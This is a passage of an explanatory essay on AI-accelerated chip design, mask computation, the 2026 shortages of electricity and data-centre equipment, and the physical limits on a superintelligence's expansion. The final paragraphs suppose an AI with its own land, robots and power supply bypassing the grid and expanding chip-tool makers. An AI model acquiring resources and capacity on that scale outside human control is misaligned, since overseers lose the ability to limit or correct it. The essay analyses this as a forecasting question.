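Suppose designing a chip takes two years and the other steps, without a new factory, take six months. If AI made the design instantaneous, a new chip would take six months instead of 30, five times faster. Several small test designs can share a wafer, so an AI could try many ideas in each round. It could also shorten each round by giving its wafers priority, because a wafer spends much of its three months waiting for machines. Three rounds in a row might then take about a year. A new manufacturing process would take longer, since engineers also have to raise the yield.

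By late 2026, AI had helped mainly with chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that their AI could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Google has used the method for several generations of its AI chips, although other researchers questioned whether Google had compared it fairly with existing software. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. Engineers could check with standard tools that the simpler circuit still gave the right answers.

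Computers have also sped up the preparation of masks. A mask's pattern has to differ from the pattern it prints on the wafer, because light spreads as it passes through the optics. Calculating the correction for one mask could take two weeks, and in 2023 Nvidia announced that its chips could do it overnight. Most of this speedup came from faster hardware, though Nvidia later used AI to roughly double the speed again. Neither improvement shortens the time a wafer spends in the factory.

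### Shortages in 2026

AI developers now face physical limits too. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency also warns, in its November 2026 outlook, of strain on electricity grids and equipment supply. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that planned data centres in some of the fastest-growing markets would need more power than the current peak demand there. Fewer than a hundred large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand.

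The shortages affect almost every part of a data centre. In June, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) listed shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and *advanced packaging*, which joins processors and memory in a single unit. The IEA expects the fast memory needed for AI chips to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027.

More money has not removed these limits quickly. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025 and were expected to spend 75 per cent more in 2026, mostly on data centres. Yet the bottlenecks have kept the IEA's central projection for 2030 close to the one it published in 2025. Even so, the most advanced AI data centres have more than tripled their capacity in 18 months.

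These shortages are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would face, because many of them depend on how people run the economy today. Developers wait in queues for grid connections alongside projects that may never go ahead, and residents object to new buildings. Suppliers hesitate to build factories that may not pay for themselves before the boom ends. An AI with its own land and robots could put solar panels and batteries next to its computers and avoid the grid. Data centres will use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. A government that gave them a tenth of it could more than triple their supply without building another power station, although it would need new power lines.

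But a superintelligence that tried to expand much faster than today's companies could also run into shortages those companies never have. Chipmakers had 127 of the latest EUV machines at the end of 2021, and ASML was then aiming to make 60 a year. At that rate, making a hundred times as many as chipmakers had would take more than two centuries. An AI that wanted that many within a few years would first have to expand ASML and its thousands of suppliers, or find another way to print chips.
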